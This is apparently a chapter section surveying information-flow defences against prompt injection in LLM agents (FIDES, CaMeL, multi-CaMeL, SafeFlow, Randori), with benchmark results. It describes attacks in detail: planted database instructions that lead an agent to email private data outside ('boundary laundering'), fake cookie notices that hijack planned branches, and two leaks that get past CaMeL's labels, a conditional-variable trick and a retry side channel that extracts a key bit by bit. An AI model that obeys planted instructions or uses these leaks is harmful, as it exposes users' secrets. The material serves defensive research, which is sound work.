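Costa and colleagues at Microsoft took a different approach with FIDES. Its planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, selects one action at a time and can react to some of what it finds. The harness maintains a label for the planner's context, which starts as trusted and public, and repeats these steps:

1. A tool returns data, with a label on each field. An email's date might be trusted and its body untrusted.
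2. The harness compares each field's label with the label of the context. If showing the field would make the context's label stricter, the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner sees the field.
3. The planner chooses the next tool call and can use variable names in it.
4. The harness replaces the names with the stored values and their labels, checks the policy, and runs or blocks the call.

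Two basic policies cover most cases. An important action may run only if untrusted text has not influenced the choice of action. A message may go out only if everyone who will receive it may read its contents:

recipients ⊆ readers(contents)

The planner sometimes needs information from a variable. It can query a quarantined model about the variable, and the harness stores the answer in a new variable that carries the labels of everything the model used. The planner can also open a variable, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

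FIDES can treat short answers more leniently by including their format in the label. Suppose the engineer wants the package signed if the registry requires a signature. The quarantined model reads the rules page and answers yes or no, and the policy lets the planner act on that answer. A planted instruction could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to send out the key.

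The secrecy guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data with the same public part but different secrets, and let *g* be the effect of a particular sequence of actions. Then

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ look the same to an outsider, so do *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂)

In the release task, replacing the registry key with another key would change nothing an outsider could see, provided the agent took the same actions. The proof does not cover what an outsider can learn from which actions the agent chooses. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that covered this too, but it would have prevented agents from taking almost any visible action after reading a secret.

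Their latest version gives these results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The middle columns show the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
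| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly, such as attacks it marked as successful even though a policy had blocked the action.

Adding labels and policies alone halved the ordinary planner's success rate, which shows how damaging label explosion is in practice. FIDES recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the ordinary planner with policies by 16 points. The paper's summary reports that hiding data in variables reduced task success by only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1 with the policies off. For GPT-4o, the same comparison shows a loss of 23.7 points.

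The set-up favoured FIDES in one respect. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company does not know in advance where an attacker will plant text.

The harness in these tests hid only untrusted data in variables. The planner could still see secret data, and the policies blocked any forbidden message. The results therefore do not show how well an orchestrator works when it cannot read the secrets it handles.

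Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature that distinguishes public from private data and trusted from untrusted data.

### Labels that cross from one agent to another

Giving each agent its own CaMeL does not protect the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

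The database agent and the orchestrator handled the record as a variable and followed their programs. But the orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its delegation message. The notification agent's privileged model treated that message as its user's request and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. Delegation again lost the data's provenance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if users can ask for any combination of tools, some request can cause it in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data.

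Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each delegation message into a plain-language instruction, which the sub-agent's privileged model reads, and a set of variables, which that model can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they pass to the sub-agent.

Under strict trust rules for delegation, if the orchestrator reads a stranger's documentation, its whole message becomes untrusted. Multi-CaMeL avoids this drawback because the model that writes the instruction has never read the documentation, so the instruction can remain trusted.

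To test it, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several sub-agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

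Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL improves only slightly on separate CaMeL agents in AgentDojo, since the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit delegation. GPT-5.5 resisted them all without help, although attacks that adapt to the model might succeed. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

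Separate CaMeL agents were enough to stop OMNI-LEAK in all five trials, because the planted text could not add a query for the private table to the database agent's program. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is expected from the design.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, so they measured protection against hijacking but not secrecy labels. In the release task, Multi-CaMeL would prevent the orchestrator from copying a file's description of the flaw into its instruction to the web researcher, but the orchestrator could still pass the file as a variable. The web researcher's program could then put the file's contents into a search query unless a policy prevented it.

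The method also assumes that agents form a tree and communicate only with the agent above or below them. The shared filesystem in OpenAI's Agents API and direct messages between Claude Code's sub-agents would both bypass it. *SafeFlow* (2026) instead tracks labels across a whole multi-agent workflow and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the entire workflow. In its example, one step reads an access token from a settings file, another rewrites the text, and a third prepares an email to an outsider. The token's label survives the rewriting, so SafeFlow blocks the email. However, a model assigns some of the labels and reconstructs the context for the check, and it can get either wrong.

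### Wrong labels and deliberate exceptions

By default, FIDES treats the user's message as trusted and public, so if the engineer pasted the description of the flaw into the request, FIDES would let the orchestrator send it to the web researcher. CaMeL's privileged model also reads the whole request. The company would have to label such a request as secret, or keep the description in a labelled file and have the engineer refer to the file by name.

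Other labels are guesses, as when Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Text that the harness adds automatically, such as the commit titles that Claude Code puts into most new contexts, also needs labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using digital signatures to justify less strict labels, for example when a known maintainer has signed the documentation. A signature would help establish whether to trust a text, but not who may read it.

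Strict labels also block some legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file. Garby and colleagues allow exceptions with a command, `endorse`, that marks chosen data as trusted. Their agent, Randori, decides where to use the command before it reads any untrusted data. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts across three models, both times by replacing a bill with a false one that the agent had decided to trust. The researchers also give a computer-checked proof that an exception for trust does not weaken the protection of secrets.

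### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because the agent had committed to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its privileged model wrote in advance. In several cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the orchestrator's program continued as if it had received the data it requested.

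*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested advance planning on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because they had to prepare for surprises such as pop-ups and failed clicks. The best models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. Attackers could also exploit the branches. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger the branch for closing cookie notices and make the agent open a malicious site.

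Programming is a similar case, since each failed test determines the next edit. The code editor in the release task could hardly plan all its steps in advance, but the orchestrator could, because its main steps are the same whatever the fix: look up the rules, have the flaw fixed, have the notes drafted and publish. The company could therefore run only the orchestrator on a fixed program and let the code editor work freely in a sandbox without network access. The code editor's return message would be secret, and the orchestrator would handle it as a variable.

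### What an action reveals

Even if no message contains a secret, the fact that an agent acted can reveal one. Suppose the orchestrator reads a private bug report and, only if it describes a real vulnerability, asks the web researcher how to attach a security notice. The question contains nothing from the report, but anyone who sees the search can guess that the package has a flaw. Explicit secrecy in FIDES does not cover this kind of leak, or leaks through the timing of actions or the size of messages.

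To prevent such leaks, CaMeL labels any action that depends on a secret condition. Garby and colleagues found a way around this. In a simplified version of their attack, a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret condition is false. When the condition is true, the interpreter skips the second step, so it never labels the variable as secret. The program can then send an email if the variable is still "yes", and the email reveals that the condition was true.

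They found a second leak in how CaMeL handles failures. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and whether the block occurred can reveal one bit about a secret. The software that restarts the program does not track labels, so an attacker who could cause enough retries could collect a 128-bit key one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, but it inherits the first leak. Randori avoids the retry leak by testing its program on artificial data before running it on real data.

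Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for less direct influence, including reworded information, effects on decisions and information that returns later through an agent's memory. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected flows much better than FIDES across 400 scenarios. It analyses records after the agent has finished, so it can help a company discover a leak but not prevent it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that existing methods of tracking flows can slow agents considerably.

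Labels also cannot measure how much a permitted message reveals. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a recipient that is authorised and visible to outsiders. The release notes are such a case, because the writer has to produce them and everyone can read them.

The company therefore also needs to check the content. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses labels to identify the private records that may have influenced a text, and a separate model to compare the text with those records. For the release notes, the model would compare the draft with the description of the flaw if the writer had received any of it. If the writer had received only the approved list of changes, the description would not be among the records compared, and the engineer would have to notice any hint in the list.
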